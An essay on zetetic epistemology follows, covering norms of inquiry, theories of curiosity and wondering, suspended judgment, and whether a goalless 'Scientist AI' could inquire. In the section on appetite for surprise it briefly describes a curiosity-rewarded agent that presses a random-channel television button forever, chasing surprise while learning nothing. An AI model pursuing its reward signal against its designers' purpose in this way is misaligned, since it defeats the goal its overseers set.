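# Zetetic epistemology: norms of inquiry, interrogative attitudes, and whether a system that only forms accurate beliefs can inquire

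## Questions, beliefs and the norms of inquiry

Zetetic epistemology is the part of the theory of knowledge concerned with how people ought to inquire. Epistemologists have long asked what a person ought to believe, given the evidence. Zetetic epistemologists also ask which questions a person should take up, how to pursue them and when to stop. They use "inquiry" to mean the activity of trying to answer a question or understand a matter, which takes time and consists of mental or bodily acts. Most inquiry is mundane. In *Inquiry in epistemology*, Jane Friedman (2024) describes an ordinary morning in which someone looks at the clock, searches a second pantry for tea and works out whether there is time for a run, and she counts each of these as an inquiry.

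Suppose a student, Ines, needs a book and does not know whether the library has it in. She believes that the catalogue lists a copy, that the catalogue is sometimes wrong, and that the book is popular. On balance, she is about 70 percent confident that the book is on the shelf. She also wonders whether it is there, so she walks to the third floor and checks the shelf.

Ines's beliefs, questions and actions can vary independently. Her flatmate may share all her beliefs, including the 70 percent, but have no interest in the book. A librarian reshelving returns may walk the same aisle and read the same spines without wondering about this title. If Ines gives up and goes home, she may still be wondering about it on the bus, even though she is no longer doing anything to find out.

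### Propositions and questions

Ines's belief is in a proposition, which is true or false and is the kind of thing a declarative sentence expresses. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. Many, as Friedman (2024) notes in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, made up of all the ways things could be in which it is true. A credence, a degree of confidence from 0 to 1, also attaches to a proposition. Ines has a credence of 0.7 in the proposition that the book is on the shelf and, if her credences are coherent, 0.3 in the proposition that it is not.

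The object of wondering is a question, which is neither true nor false. Its answers are propositions. "Is the book on the shelf?" has two possible answers, and questions with "who" or "what" usually have more. In *Picky predicates*, Theiler, Roelofsen and Aloni (2019) consider a case with only two people, Ann and Bob. The question of who left then has three basic answers: Ann left, Bob left, and nobody left. If both left, two of these answers are true. Some questions have no true answer, such as Falbo's example in *The Zetetic* of why triangles have eight sides.

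Friedman argues that some attitudes are directed at questions and cannot be reduced to attitudes to the propositions that answer them. Wondering whether the book is in might seem to be just an attitude to two propositions, that it is in and that it is not. But people can also wonder about questions whose answers they could not list. The question of what the earth's core consists of has a possible answer for every substance there is, and a child who has no concept of sulfur cannot have any attitude to the proposition that the core consists of sulfur. The child can still wonder what the core consists of. Friedman gives this argument for suspended judgment, which is neutrality on a question that amounts to more than having no belief about it, and holds that much of her case carries over to wondering and curiosity.

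The argument works well against the view that wondering consists of separate attitudes to each answer. Someone who thinks wondering is an attitude to propositions could reply that the child has an attitude to the whole set of answers without grasping every answer in it. But that set is roughly what linguists mean by a question, so anyone who gives this reply concedes most of what Friedman wanted to show.

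### What the verbs show

English grammar seems to mark the same divide. One can believe that the book is on the shelf but not "believe whether" it is, and one can wonder whether it is there, or why it is missing, but not "wonder that" it is missing, except in the old-fashioned sense of being surprised. "Know" goes with both kinds of clause, since Ines may know that the book is in or know whether it is in. "Suspend judgment" and "be curious" behave like "wonder". Friedman takes this as a reason to read reports of wondering, curiosity and suspended judgment at face value, as reports of attitudes to questions. She does not call the argument decisive. She had written in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) that syntax should count for something but should not change anyone's mind about content by itself.

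A clause with "whether" can report a state whose object, on the usual view, is a proposition. If Ines knows whether the book is in, for example, she knows either that it is in or that it is not. Verbs with nearly the same meaning can also differ in which clauses they take. One can announce who won but not claim who won, and it would be odd to conclude that announcing and claiming have different sorts of object.

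Theiler and colleagues, who point out mismatches of this kind, go further and give both kinds of clause the same kind of meaning, a set of propositions. The difference then has to come from the verbs. They explain the case of "believe" by how it behaves under negation. Someone who says that Mary does not believe Ann left usually conveys that Mary believes Ann did not leave, as if it were taken for granted that Mary has a view one way or the other. "Mary believes whether Ann left" would assert only what is already taken for granted, and on this account that is why it sounds wrong. The oddness of the sentence therefore does not rule out that belief has the same kind of object as wondering.

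White (2021), in *On believing and hoping whether*, presents evidence against this explanation. White used speakers' ratings of several hundred English verbs to test whether verbs with the quirk of negation are worse at combining with both kinds of clause. The theory predicts a negative correlation, but White found a positive one of 0.22. White also searched two collections of English, one of more than 500 million words and the other of more than 14 billion, and found sentences such as "I struggled to believe whether I could trust the Scriptures". As a native speaker, White judged the chosen examples acceptable, though a reviewer of the paper found some of them less so. If the examples stand, the textbook contrast between "believe" and "know" is only a tendency. But the sentence about the Scriptures doesn't suggest that believing is a way of asking, so the case for questions as a separate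 kind of content rests more safely on the example of the child and the earth's core, which doesn't depend on how English verbs are used.

Even if grammar showed that some attitude has a question as its object, it would not show what sort of attitude it is. Ines can understand the question of what time a lecture starts without caring about the answer, and she can still understand it once she knows that the lecture starts at noon, but it would be strange for her to keep wondering. Philosophers use the term "interrogative attitude" for states of mind such as wondering and curiosity, which are directed at a question rather than a proposition. Friedman excludes mere understanding by requiring that the state be like asking, which typically involves wanting the answer. Evidence about which sentences are acceptable will not settle whether this is a desire for knowledge or something else, because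 that dispute is about the mind.

### Norms on forming beliefs and norms on having them

A norm of belief, often called an epistemic norm in the literature, is a rule about which beliefs to form or hold given one's evidence. The most familiar is to follow the evidence. If a reliable catalogue lists the book as available, Ines may believe that it is in, and many epistemologists would add that she ought to. A stricter norm, which Timothy Williamson and others have defended, is to believe only what one knows. The two norms give different results when good evidence misleads. If another reader slipped the book into a bag a minute ago, Ines still has excellent evidence that it is in, so her belief follows the evidence norm. But the belief is false, and nobody can know a falsehood, so she has broken the knowledge norm without being able to tell.

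Norms of belief can apply to acts or to states. Forming a belief, which epistemologists often call judging, is something that happens at a time. Having a belief is a state, and it can last for years without anyone noticing it. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, writes out both versions of the evidence norm:

- **For acts:** someone who has excellent evidence for a proposition at a time may judge at that time that it is true.
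- **For states:** someone who has excellent evidence for a proposition at a time may, at that time, have the belief that it is true.

Replace "may" with "ought to" and each permission becomes a requirement. Friedman treats knowledge in the same way. Whoever is in a position to know something may come to know it, or on the stronger version ought to. (This is a different thing from "believe only what you know", which rules out beliefs that fall short of knowledge and never requires anyone to acquire any.)

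The difference between acts and states matters once someone is inquiring, because judging takes attention. While Ines scans the shelf, she could instead count the ceiling lamps or work out from her date of birth how many days she has been alive. She is in a position to know both. Having those beliefs would not hinder her search, but forming them now would interrupt it. Unlike a norm on states, a norm on acts has to take account of that interruption. Friedman doubts that anyone can keep the two kinds of norm separate for long, since the best explanation of why someone ought to form a belief is presumably that they ought to have it.

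None of these norms gives Ines a reason to go to the library. That reason has to come from a zetetic norm, a norm of inquiry about which questions to take up, how to pursue them or when to stop. Friedman's main example is the zetetic instrumental principle (ZIP): anyone who wants to figure out a question ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out.

Some philosophers think that such norms fall outside epistemology. Friedman quotes a case from Thomas Kelly in which someone hears a strange noise, turns round to find out what made it, and sees a cat. Kelly holds that turning round is rational as a means of learning the source of the noise, while believing that the cat made it is rational as a response to evidence. He counts only the second kind of rationality as epistemic. Many epistemologists rely on the same distinction, often without arguing for it. On this view, assessing the belief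 about the cat is part of their subject, but assessing the decision to turn round is not.

### From belief to inquiry

The word "zetetic" comes from a Greek verb for seeking or inquiring, and the Greek adjective meant "devoted to inquiry". Friedman uses it more loosely, for anything related to inquiry. Philosophers have long been concerned with inquiry. Sextus Empiricus, the main recorder of ancient Pyrrhonian scepticism, sorted philosophers into those who think they have found the truth, those who think nobody can grasp it, and the sceptics, who are still investigating. Falbo recounts that Kant, in his lectures on logic, called the Pyrrhonian sceptic "the zeteticus". The best-known puzzle about inquiry comes from Plato's *Meno*: how can people look into what virtue is if they do not already know what it is?

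Modern epistemologists have mostly neglected inquiry in favour of knowledge, belief and justification, according to the topic summary on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. One exception, singled out by Falbo, is Christopher Hookway. In 2006 Hookway attacked what he called the doxastic paradigm, the assumption that epistemology should evaluate beliefs and similar states. He wanted a theory of how it is possible to be good at inquiry. Another exception is Jaakko Hintikka, who proposed in 2007 to build epistemology on a logic of questions and answers.

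Zetetic epistemology grew out of a narrower problem, the nature of suspended judgment. In papers from 2013, Friedman argued that suspending judgment is more than lacking a belief and that its object is a question. Her 2017 paper argued that nobody suspends judgment without inquiring, or inquires without suspending judgment. Her 2020 paper moved from this state of mind to norms, arguing that familiar norms of belief are in tension with the norms of inquiry. Thorstad (2021) opened *Inquiry and the epistemic* by stating that epistemology had "taken a zetetic turn". The same year, Christoph Kelp published a book defending the view that epistemology simply is the theory of inquiry.

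Philosophers have used the phrase "zetetic turn" in more than one way. Thorstad used it for the study of norms of inquiry alongside norms of belief. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, uses it for the much stronger thesis that all epistemic norms are norms of inquiry, and argues against that thesis partly on the ground that norms of inquiry are practical. One can support studying both kinds of norms while rejecting the stronger thesis, which is close to Thorstad's own position.

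By the end of 2023 there was enough work for a survey article, Haziza's *Norms of Inquiry* (2023). Thorstad has since written a book, *Inquiry Under Bounds*, which argues that some apparent lapses of reasoning, such as letting a first guess weigh heavily on later estimates, are rational for people with little information and few chances to get more. Syndicate hosted a symposium on the book, which opens with *Symposium Introduction*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the discipline's standard reference work, added a new entry on inquiry by Falbo, Thorstad and Dennis Whitcomb on 17 November 2026, according to its *What's New* (2026) page.

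### Beliefs without questions

Almost everyone in this literature assumes an inquirer who has both beliefs and questions, but norms of belief do not require questions. Imagine a belief-only system that has accurate, well-supported beliefs or credences and no interrogative attitudes. Given Ines's evidence, it has a credence of 0.7 that the book is on the shelf, which is what the evidence warrants, so it fully satisfies the evidence norm. It may also believe, correctly, that looking at the shelf would settle the matter. But it does not wonder whether the book is there, which raises the question of whether it could inquire.

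If a system that only forms accurate beliefs can inquire, then inquiry does not require wondering, and accurate beliefs (perhaps including beliefs about which observations would be informative) are enough to start an inquiry. Otherwise, inquiry requires something in addition to beliefs. Friedman holds that an inquirer must be in a goal-directed state of mind that aims at resolving the question.

That answer matters to the designers of the Scientist AI, a system proposed by LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They want an AI that explains and predicts the world without goals of its own, and they want it to be useful in science, which is inquiry on a large scale. If inquiry requires a goal, even one as mild as finding something out, then either the Scientist AI does not itself inquire, and people have to supply the questions and pursue the answers, or it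 has at least one goal, and its designers need to know what it would do to achieve that goal.

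## What curiosity and wondering are

If Friedman is right that an inquirer must be in a goal-directed state of mind, the obvious candidates are curiosity and wondering. A state is goal-directed if anyone in it is disposed to favour some outcomes over others and to choose acts that bring them about. Philosophers disagree about the nature of both curiosity and wondering. Some think curiosity is a desire, others think it is an attitude of its own kind, and one recent theory reduces it to urges to sniff, look and prod. The accounts differ mainly over which outcome a curious creature favours.

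Rats make a good test case for curiosity because they cannot describe their own states of mind. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, describes a 1934 study in which rats that had never found food outside their cages favoured whichever arm of a maze they had not just visited. Later experimenters found no such strong preference in mazes whose two arms soon led to the same place, so the rats seem to be looking for a new place and not just a different turn. Rats will also cross an electrified floor to explore somewhere new, even when they are neither hungry nor thirsty.

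### Attitudes to questions

In *Curious to Know*, Haziza (2022) uses "interrogativism" for the view that curiosity has a question as its content and does not reduce to a desire or to any other attitude to a proposition. Friedman (2013) and the philosopher of mind Peter Carruthers (2018) defended this view. On this view, the content of the rat's curiosity is the question of what is down there. Its curiosity moves it to do things that tend to answer the question, and it does not have to think about its own knowledge.

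Haziza notes that everyone in the debate agrees that curiosity relates a creature to a question. They disagree about whether this relation consists in something more familiar. Someone who wants to know what is in the right arm is also related to that question, but only because they want the proposition that they know what is there to be true. Interrogativists deny that curiosity relates a creature to a question in this indirect way.

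Curiosity of this kind is goal-directed, because the creature prefers to have the question settled and acts to settle it. To be curious, a machine would have to represent the question and be motivated to find out which possible answer is true. A list of probabilities for what might be in the right arm would supply the possible answers but not the motivation.

### The desire to know

The older view is that curiosity is a desire to know. Haziza defends it but thinks its simplest version is wrong. Someone who has run out of medicine may want to know whether the pharmacy is open without being curious about it. People can also want knowledge they already have, in the sense that they would hate to lose it, but they are not curious about what they know. Friedman imagines a box whose contents will kill anyone who learns what they are. A person could be very curious about what is in the box and still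 say sincerely, "I don't want to know."

Haziza's solution is to restrict which desires count as curiosity. The desire must be for knowledge for its own sake, which excludes the pharmacy case, and it must be a desire to *come* to know, which excludes knowledge one already has. It need not outweigh other desires. Someone on a diet may want chocolate and yet, all things considered, not want it, and the person with the box may want to know in the same way. Haziza therefore defines curiosity about a question as "a some-things-considered intrinsic desire to come to know" the answer.

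Haziza's new argument for this view rests on a way of speaking that earlier writers had ignored. People say that they are curious to try a dessert or to meet the neighbours. It sounds contradictory to add that they have no desire to do so, which suggests that being curious to do something is a kind of wanting to do it. But one can want to do something without being curious to do it. Suppose Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting and goes to see it. A few days later she wants to see it again because it would give her pleasure, but she is no longer curious to see it, because she now knows what it looks like. Haziza concludes that to be curious to do something is to want to do it in order to know something. One can also be curious to know who won but not curious to guess who won or to be sure about it, which Haziza takes as a sign that only knowledge satisfies curiosity.

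This is evidence about words, and the dispute over "believe whether" shows how far such evidence can mislead. An interrogativist could reply that curiosity normally produces a desire to find out, so people expect the two together. In *Curiosity and Ignorance*, Inan (2016) holds that awareness of ignorance can arouse curiosity, and that strong enough curiosity causes a desire to know. If so, someone only mildly curious could say "I'm curious why dogs bark, but I have no desire to know why" without sounding confused. But the sentence sounds confused however mild the curiosity, which favours Haziza.

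Dennis Whitcomb had tried to combine the two views by treating curiosity as a desire that has a question as its content and that only knowledge satisfies. Haziza objects that two different desires could then have the same content. Wanting to know what Bob is doing differs from wanting to see what Bob is doing, since a phone call might satisfy the first desire but not the second. But if desires had questions as contents, the content of both would be the question of what Bob is doing.

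On the desire-to-know account, the rat wants to know what is in the right arm just for the sake of knowing. This desire is plainly goal-directed, and its goal is a change in the rat, from not knowing to knowing. Critics of the account doubt that a rat could have such a desire.

### Can a rat want to know?

The critics object that a desire to know requires metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. They argue that such a desire is about one's own state of mind, so a creature must be able to represent that state to have the desire. Infants and many animals can be curious but seem unable to do this, so the critics conclude that curiosity cannot be a desire to know.

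There is good evidence that animals are curious. Nagel cites an experiment in which rhesus monkeys gave up juice to learn the outcomes of gambles, although the information was no use to them, and gave up more when the odds were closer to even. There is much less evidence that they can represent their own minds. Carruthers, in *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, points out that researchers still dispute whether even monkeys can represent states of mind as such.

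Haziza replies that the critics apply a double standard. People say that a cat is curious, but they also say that it wants to look out of the window, which is a desire about what the cat itself sees. If everyday talk is evidence that cats are curious, it is equally evidence that they have desires about their own perception. The objection that wanting to know takes more sophistication than being curious assumes that the two are different, which is the point at issue.

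Haziza also thinks the critics exaggerate what a desire to know requires. A curious animal seeks information when it lacks it and stops when it has it, so it must have some way of detecting whether it knows. Haziza holds that this is enough for a desire to know, because an agent can desire a condition without having a concept of it if the agent can reliably detect whether the condition is met and, when it isn't, acts in ways that reliably bring it about.

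Carruthers disagrees and compares curiosity with hunger. Hunger serves to get nutrients into the body and goes away when they arrive, but a hungry animal need not aim to consume nutrients. It may just want to eat *that*. Carruthers accepts that curiosity serves to produce knowledge and that knowledge ends it. But he denies that this makes knowledge the curious animal's goal, because he thinks a desire to know requires a mental representation of knowing.

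The dispute is about what it takes to desire something, and further experiments on rats are unlikely to settle it. Haziza's standard is low enough for animals to meet, and it is no higher for machines. A machine would need to be able to detect whether it knows the answer to a question, and be disposed to act until it knows the answer, with no further goal. On Carruthers's stricter standard, it would also have to represent its own knowledge, which may be easier for a program that keeps a record of what it has established than for a rat.

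### Urges to investigate

Carruthers has since given up interrogativism too. In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* he argues that it still attributes too much to simple animals, because a creature that asks where something is needs a general concept of *where*. Interrogativism also does not easily explain gradual learning. Any single fact about a maze would answer the question "What is around here?", yet a rat that has learned one fact keeps exploring, and its interest fades gradually. An interrogativist could reply that the rat's real question is what the main landmarks are, in enough detail to find its way around, but Carruthers doubts that a rat has such an elaborate question in mind.

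He also asks how curiosity could compete with other motives. Someone who meets a bear may be both afraid of it and curious about what it will do. Many psychologists think the brain weighs such motives by how good or bad each prospect seems. Running away or staying to watch can seem good, but it is unclear how the question of what the bear will do could itself seem good or bad.

On the motoric theory, the rat's curiosity begins with a signal of ignorance. Many scientists model recognition as a race in which groups of neurons, each representing one possibility, build up activity until one reaches a threshold. Carruthers proposes that a further group also competes and tends to win when nothing familiar fits. Its activity carries the information that the rat does not know what is there, although the rat needs no concept of ignorance or awareness of itself. The signal triggers urges to approach,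 sniff and look. The rat's brain predicts what these movements will be like and what they will lead to. These predictions seem more or less attractive, so the rat can weigh exploring against eating or hiding. If it explores, it finds learning rewarding, and as it learns, the signal weakens and the urges fade.

No part of this process represents a question. Carruthers does not object to saying that the signal and the urges together pose the question of what is down there, but he thinks that saying so explains nothing further. He believes the theory also covers human curiosity. A child hears an adult ask what will happen next in a story, then finds out when the adult turns the page. The child learns that asking leads to the reward of finding out, and starts to ask. Adults become curious about the origins of the universe because learning about related topics has rewarded them before.

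The theory is least convincing for curiosity of this last kind. One person may be curious about the origins of the universe and another about the causes of global warming, and both may feel an urge to pick up their phones. Carruthers can say that they expect different results, but it is hard to describe the difference without mentioning their questions. The problem doesn't arise for the rat, because the object of its curiosity is in front of it.

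Carruthers now describes curiosity as goal-directed in a weak sense. A rat in a maze chooses to explore because it favours exploring and the rewards it expects from exploring. It ends up knowing what is in the right arm, but that was never its goal. To be curious in this sense, a machine would need a signal that rises and falls with its ignorance, a set of investigative acts that the signal prompts, and a reward for learning. It would not have to represent questions or its own mind.

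### An appetite for surprise

Nagel starts from much the same evidence but concludes that animal curiosity *is* a desire for knowledge. She draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Animals learn when events violate their expectations, and Nagel argues that for a curious animal, surprise is itself a reward. The rat takes the right arm because it does not know what is there, and acting in such situations has led to surprises before. It can feel surprise without understanding what knowledge is, but surprise generally indicates that it has learned something, so its appetite for surprise amounts to a desire to gain knowledge. Nagel compares curiosity with thirst, which depends on neurons that respond to ion concentrations in the forebrain but serves to keep the whole body's fluids in balance.

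This account explains why curious animals seek out uncertainty, which Nagel thinks an earlier version of Carruthers's view did not. Hungry rats that return to a cage with fresh bedding will explore the bedding before they touch the food, even if nothing odd has caught their attention. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan, people waiting in a room could pass the time by clicking trick pens. On average they clicked 4.2 pens that might shock them, 1.7 that they knew were harmless, and 1.0 that they knew would shock them. The motoric theory also starts from a signal of ignorance, so it faces a similar objection. Carruthers can answer that rats and people expect exploring to be rewarding.

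On Nagel's account, some machines are already curious. Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded video-game agents whenever the result of an action differed from what the agents had predicted, and these agents explored large mazes better than agents rewarded only for points. The chess program AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, and Nagel describes it as having superhuman knowledge of chess and "no curiosity whatsoever". It didn't need curiosity because a chess game soon ends and the result shows whether its moves were good. Its successor, MuZero, scored no points in a million rounds of training on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which an average person scores about 4,700. Players of that game must complete a long and exact series of moves before earning any points.

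But an appetite for surprise can also lead away from knowledge. If a curious agent finds a button that switches a television to a random channel, it may keep pressing it forever. It would get plenty of surprise and learn almost nothing, so one could conclude that it wanted only surprise. Nagel can reply that curiosity has the function of producing knowledge, even if it sometimes misfires. Carruthers agrees about the function, but the two disagree about whether having that function makes a state a desire for knowledge, which was also the issue between Carruthers and Haziza.

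Curiosity is goal-directed on Nagel's account, since an agent can learn to pass up a small surprise for bigger ones later. To be curious in this sense, a machine would need expectations about the world and a reward for finding them wrong.

### Wondering

Curiosity and wondering can each occur without the other. Drucker (2022), in *Wondering on and with Purpose*, imagines a teacher rushing to submit grades who notices a gash on a friend's hand. The teacher is curious how it happened but has no time to wonder about it. In another example, someone who has misplaced their phone passes the time by wondering whether the word "power" has a Romance or Germanic origin. They are not curious about the answer, and any other question would have passed the time just as well. Drucker concludes that wondering is an activity that takes time and attention, which curiosity doesn't have to.

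Drucker holds that to wonder about a question is to consider enough of its possible answers, as answers to it. Certain mechanisms guide this process, and their function is to improve the person's opinions about the answers. The process stops if the person becomes certain of one answer. The person need not want the improvement. Similarly, the function of young animals' play is to make them better hunters, but they do not play because they want to hunt well. Drucker's is the only one of these accounts on which a machine could have the attitude without favouring any outcome. The machine would need to compare possible answers to a question, guided by a process that its designers or its training had shaped to improve its opinions.

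Teague (2024), in *Wondering and Epistemic Desires*, agrees that idle wonderers may not want to know the answer, but argues that they always want to understand the question better. To understand a question is to grasp what would answer it and how the possible answers bear on one another and on other questions. The person without a phone is working towards this understanding when they ask whether the "-er" in "power" suggests a Germanic origin and then remember the French "pouvoir".

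Teague objects to Drucker's account of wondering by describing a pill that makes a voice in the taker's head propose definitions of justice and refute them one by one. The taker considers many possible answers, and the pill has the function of improving their view of the question, so Drucker's conditions seem to hold. But the taker is only listening to the voice, not wondering. Similarly, a tired student who nods along in class, considering each answer the teacher suggests, isn't wondering, even if the student wants to know which is right. People who wonder come up with possible answers themselves and relate them to what they already know. Teague thinks they make this effort because they want to understand.

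The pill example shows that Drucker's definition is incomplete, but the missing element may not be a desire. Drucker could require that the possible answers come from the wonderer's own knowledge, which would exclude both the pill and the teacher. Teague also counts a state as a desire because of what it does, much as Haziza does, and admits that the mechanisms Drucker describes might therefore be desires. If so, the machine that seemed to wonder without favouring any outcome would have a desire. Whether such a machine has a goal may then depend less on how it works than on how broadly one defines "desire".

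Deigan, in *Wondering as Appetitive Desire*, argues that wondering is a desire like a craving. Friedman and Drucker had objected that wondering is something people do, whereas a desire is a state they are in. We can say that someone is wondering whether it will rain, but not that they are "desiring to know" whether it will. Deigan replies that we can also say someone is craving chocolate, and that craving is a way of desiring. People can consider the possible answers to a question slowly, carefully or because someone tells them to, but they cannot wonder in these ways, just as they cannot crave chocolate slowly or on command. On this account, the idle wonderer is like someone who looks into the fridge and starts craving yogurt.

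Deigan finds it plausible that cravings do not answer to reasons. If so, and if wondering is a kind of craving, nobody would be irrational merely for wondering or failing to wonder, although wondering about a question might still give someone a reason to inquire into it. Zetetic norms could then apply to whether Ines walks to the library, but not to whether she wonders about the book.

These accounts differ on whether the rat wonders. Teague holds that someone who thinks of the question of what time it is and immediately checks a watch acts on a desire to know without wondering. The same is true of a rat that runs straight down the right arm. To wonder, it would have to pause at the junction and consider what might be there, which Drucker's definition also requires. On Deigan's account, the rat could be wondering as it ran, provided that it craved to find out.

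### What each account requires

| Account | The rat's state | Goal-directed? | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogativism | Curious, with the question of what is there as content | Yes, towards an answer | A question and a push to settle it |
| Desire to know | Wants to come to know what is there | Yes, towards knowing | Detection of its own ignorance, and a tendency to act until it knows, for no further end |
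| Motoric theory | Has urges to approach and sniff | Weakly, towards exploring | An ignorance signal, acts that it prompts, and a reward for learning |
| Appetite for surprise | Seeks what it cannot predict | Yes, towards surprise and so knowledge | Expectations, and a reward when they fail |
| Wondering as guided considering | Wonders only if it considers what might be there | It has a function, but the wonderer needs no goal | A process, shaped to improve its opinions, that compares answers |
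| Wondering as wanting to understand | Wonders only if it works out possibilities for itself | Yes, towards understanding | The ability to generate and relate answers, and a desire to understand |
| Wondering as craving | Wonders if it craves to find out | Yes, towards knowing | Something that works like a craving |

In *What is it to have an inquisitive attitude?*, Gaultier (2024) assumes that everyone who inquires into a question shares one attitude towards it, and tests whether that attitude is doubt, curiosity, wondering, or a desire such as the desire to know. To pass, a candidate must be necessary and sufficient for having an inquisitive attitude.

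All four have difficulty with this test. Ines wants to know whether the book is in because she needs it, so on Haziza's definition she is inquiring without being curious. Friedman counts a look at the clock as an inquiry, but on Teague's account it need not involve wondering. The desire to know does better, since both Ines and the person looking at the clock have it. But Teague describes a student in an exam who wants to know the answer to the hard last question, and so hurries through the earlier ones without giving the last any thought. The student has not yet begun to inquire into that question. Whether this counts against the desire to know depends on whether someone can have an inquisitive attitude before starting to inquire. Doubt is not enough either, since most people are in doubt about whether they have eaten an even number of grapes and have no interest in finding out. Doubt could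 still be necessary, but only if nobody can inquire into a question while sure of the answer.

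## Suspended judgment, and whether an inquirer must lack the answer

Most people don't know whether they have eaten an even number of grapes and have never considered it, and it would be odd to say that they have suspended judgment. Someone who tries to work it out, finds that no record could settle it, and concludes that the number may be odd or even does seem to have suspended judgment. Philosophers disagree about how this person differs from the others. If Friedman is right, the difference is an inquiring state of mind, and everyone in such a state has suspended judgment. It would follow that something has gone wrong whenever people inquire into what they already know.

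### More than having no belief

People sometimes use "suspending judgment" to mean having no belief about a matter. Friedman thinks this definition makes suspending judgment far too easy, and quotes Ralph Wedgwood's remark that "even rocks and numbers have that property", meaning the property of having no belief. The definition would also mean that people suspend judgment on questions they have never considered. Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, imagines Satsuki, who knows that Saturn has several moons but has never thought about how many. She is not yet undecided about the number, though she would be if someone asked her.

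Adding that the person must have considered the question does not help much, because someone might think about it for a second and lack a belief for some unrelated reason. Another proposal also requires the person to believe that they do not know the answer. Friedman's counterexample is the question of what colour Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari was. Anyone who realises that Jefferson had no Ferrari will believe none of the answers and will know that they cannot know the answer, but they have not suspended judgment about the colour.

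Friedman therefore treats suspended judgment as an attitude in its own right, which Scott Sturgeon calls "committed neutrality". In her more recent paper, she says that people who neither believe an answer to a question nor suspend judgment about it are in the "null state". Satsuki is in the null state about the number of Saturn's moons. This distinction creates a puzzle about why anyone suspends judgment. If Ines has poor evidence about the book, she has good reason not to believe that it is in or that it is out, but she could avoid both beliefs by staying in the null state, so she needs some further reason to suspend judgment.

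Friedman also denies that suspending judgment requires having no belief. People can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing, so she sees no reason why someone could not believe an answer to a question while suspending judgment on it, though this would be a defect. Some philosophers explain such conflicts by dividing the mind into fragments that guide different parts of a person's behaviour. Flamini (2024) replies in *On Interrogative Inquiries Without Suspended Judgement and Doxastic Neutrality* that on these theories each fragment is coherent on its own, so the person is still neutral within the fragment that suspends judgment.

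### A fair coin

A person can suspend judgment without having a credence of 0.5. Suppose Ben tosses a fair coin and covers it before looking. He has a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads, and he may well have suspended judgment about it. Ines has a credence of 0.7 that the book is on the shelf, and she has not made up her mind either.

In 2013 Friedman argued that suspending judgment cannot be defined as having a credence in some range around 0.5. She started from the principle that someone with no evidence for or against an ordinary proposition may suspend judgment about it. A person with no evidence about any of ten independent propositions also has no evidence about whether all ten are true, so they may suspend judgment about each proposition and about whether all ten are true. But if suspending judgment on each means giving it a credence of 0.5, their credence that all ten are true should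 be 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.001. With more propositions it would be even lower. A range wide enough to include such credences would also include people who would ordinarily count as disbelieving.

A critic could answer that the person does have evidence about the ten taken together, because long lists of unrelated guesses are rarely all true. For example, if Ben tosses ten coins, he knows that the chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, so he might reasonably believe that they did not all land heads.

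The single coin better supports the difference because it shows that a credence of 0.5 is not enough for suspended judgment. A belief-only system that knows the coin is fair will have a credence of 0.5 in heads, which correctly reflects the chances. Ben, who is about to lift his hand, has the same credence but also wonders how the coin landed. Someone who reduces suspended judgment to credence can rightly say that the system is as neutral as Ben, but the dispute is over whether suspended judgment requires more than neutrality. Some philosophers accept that it does and still hope to explain it in terms of credences, by adding credences about the thinker's own evidence or attitudes.

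### Suspending as a way of asking

Friedman's solution to the puzzle is that people suspend judgment in order to inquire. She uses "inquiring" for a state of mind as well as an activity. A detective who picks up items at a crime scene to find out who committed the crime is in this state of mind, but a rubbish collector who picks up the same items is not. The detective remains in it after going home, because the question is still on the detective's "research agenda", Friedman's term for the list of questions a person wants to answer. Friedman compares this state of mind with curiosity, since someone may be curious about a question for life and never do anything about it.

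Friedman's argument that inquirers suspend judgment starts from sentences such as "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won", which sound terrible. Jason Stanley explains this by claiming that anyone who wonders about a question does not know the answer, so such sentences cannot be true. Friedman thinks they can be true. She describes knowing that her keys are in her tennis bag and still spending twenty minutes wondering where they are. When the answer comes back to her, she remembers it rather than learning it again, so she knew it all along.

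Since it is possible to wonder about what one knows, Friedman concludes that the problem with doing so is normative. She proposes the *ignorance norm*: someone who knows the answer to a question ought not to have an interrogative attitude toward it at that time. She then looks for an explanation. Knowing something involves believing it, so if wondering and curiosity involve suspending judgment, anyone who wonders about what they know both believes an answer and suspends judgment on the question. This is a familiar kind of conflict, like believing both that it is raining and that it is not.

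Suspended judgment is not the only way to explain why it is odd to be curious about what one already knows. If curiosity is a desire to come to know, as Haziza holds, then people who are curious about what they know want to get something they already have.

In 2013, Friedman thought that someone who starts wondering about a question for the first time and is immediately interrupted, perhaps by fainting, has not got far enough to suspend judgment. Matthew McGrath has since used this example as a counterexample to her view, and Friedman now rejects her earlier verdict. She thinks that people faced with a question first try to understand it and search their memory for the answer. If they find none and decide to work it out, they open the question, which is the same thing as suspending judgment about it. On this view, a person who faints during the memory search has not yet started to wonder,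 and one who faints later has already suspended judgment.

Friedman gives several reasons, none of which she considers decisive, for thinking that everyone who suspends judgment is in an inquiring state of mind. People who learn that Jefferson had no Ferrari ought to stop both wondering and suspending judgment about its colour. If suspending judgment is a way of asking, a single explanation covers both. Wondering, curiosity and deliberation all aim at an answer, so if they all involve suspended judgment, it would be natural for suspended judgment to have that aim too. Ordinary usage also offers some support, since officials suspend a match rather than cancel it when they mean to resume it.

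The Ferrari example is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who suspends judgment about the colour of a car assumes that there was a car. That assumption is enough to explain why they should stop suspending judgment once they learn there wasn't one, whether or not they ever wanted to know the colour.

### People who have stopped asking

People often seem to suspend judgment at the end of an inquiry, when they give up. Suppose a detective has spent years trying to find out how a thief escaped, has no leads left and thinks it very unlikely that she will ever know. Friedman replies that the detective may still be curious after she stops searching, and reasonably so. Someone may likewise be deeply curious about how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512 while knowing that they cannot get any more evidence.

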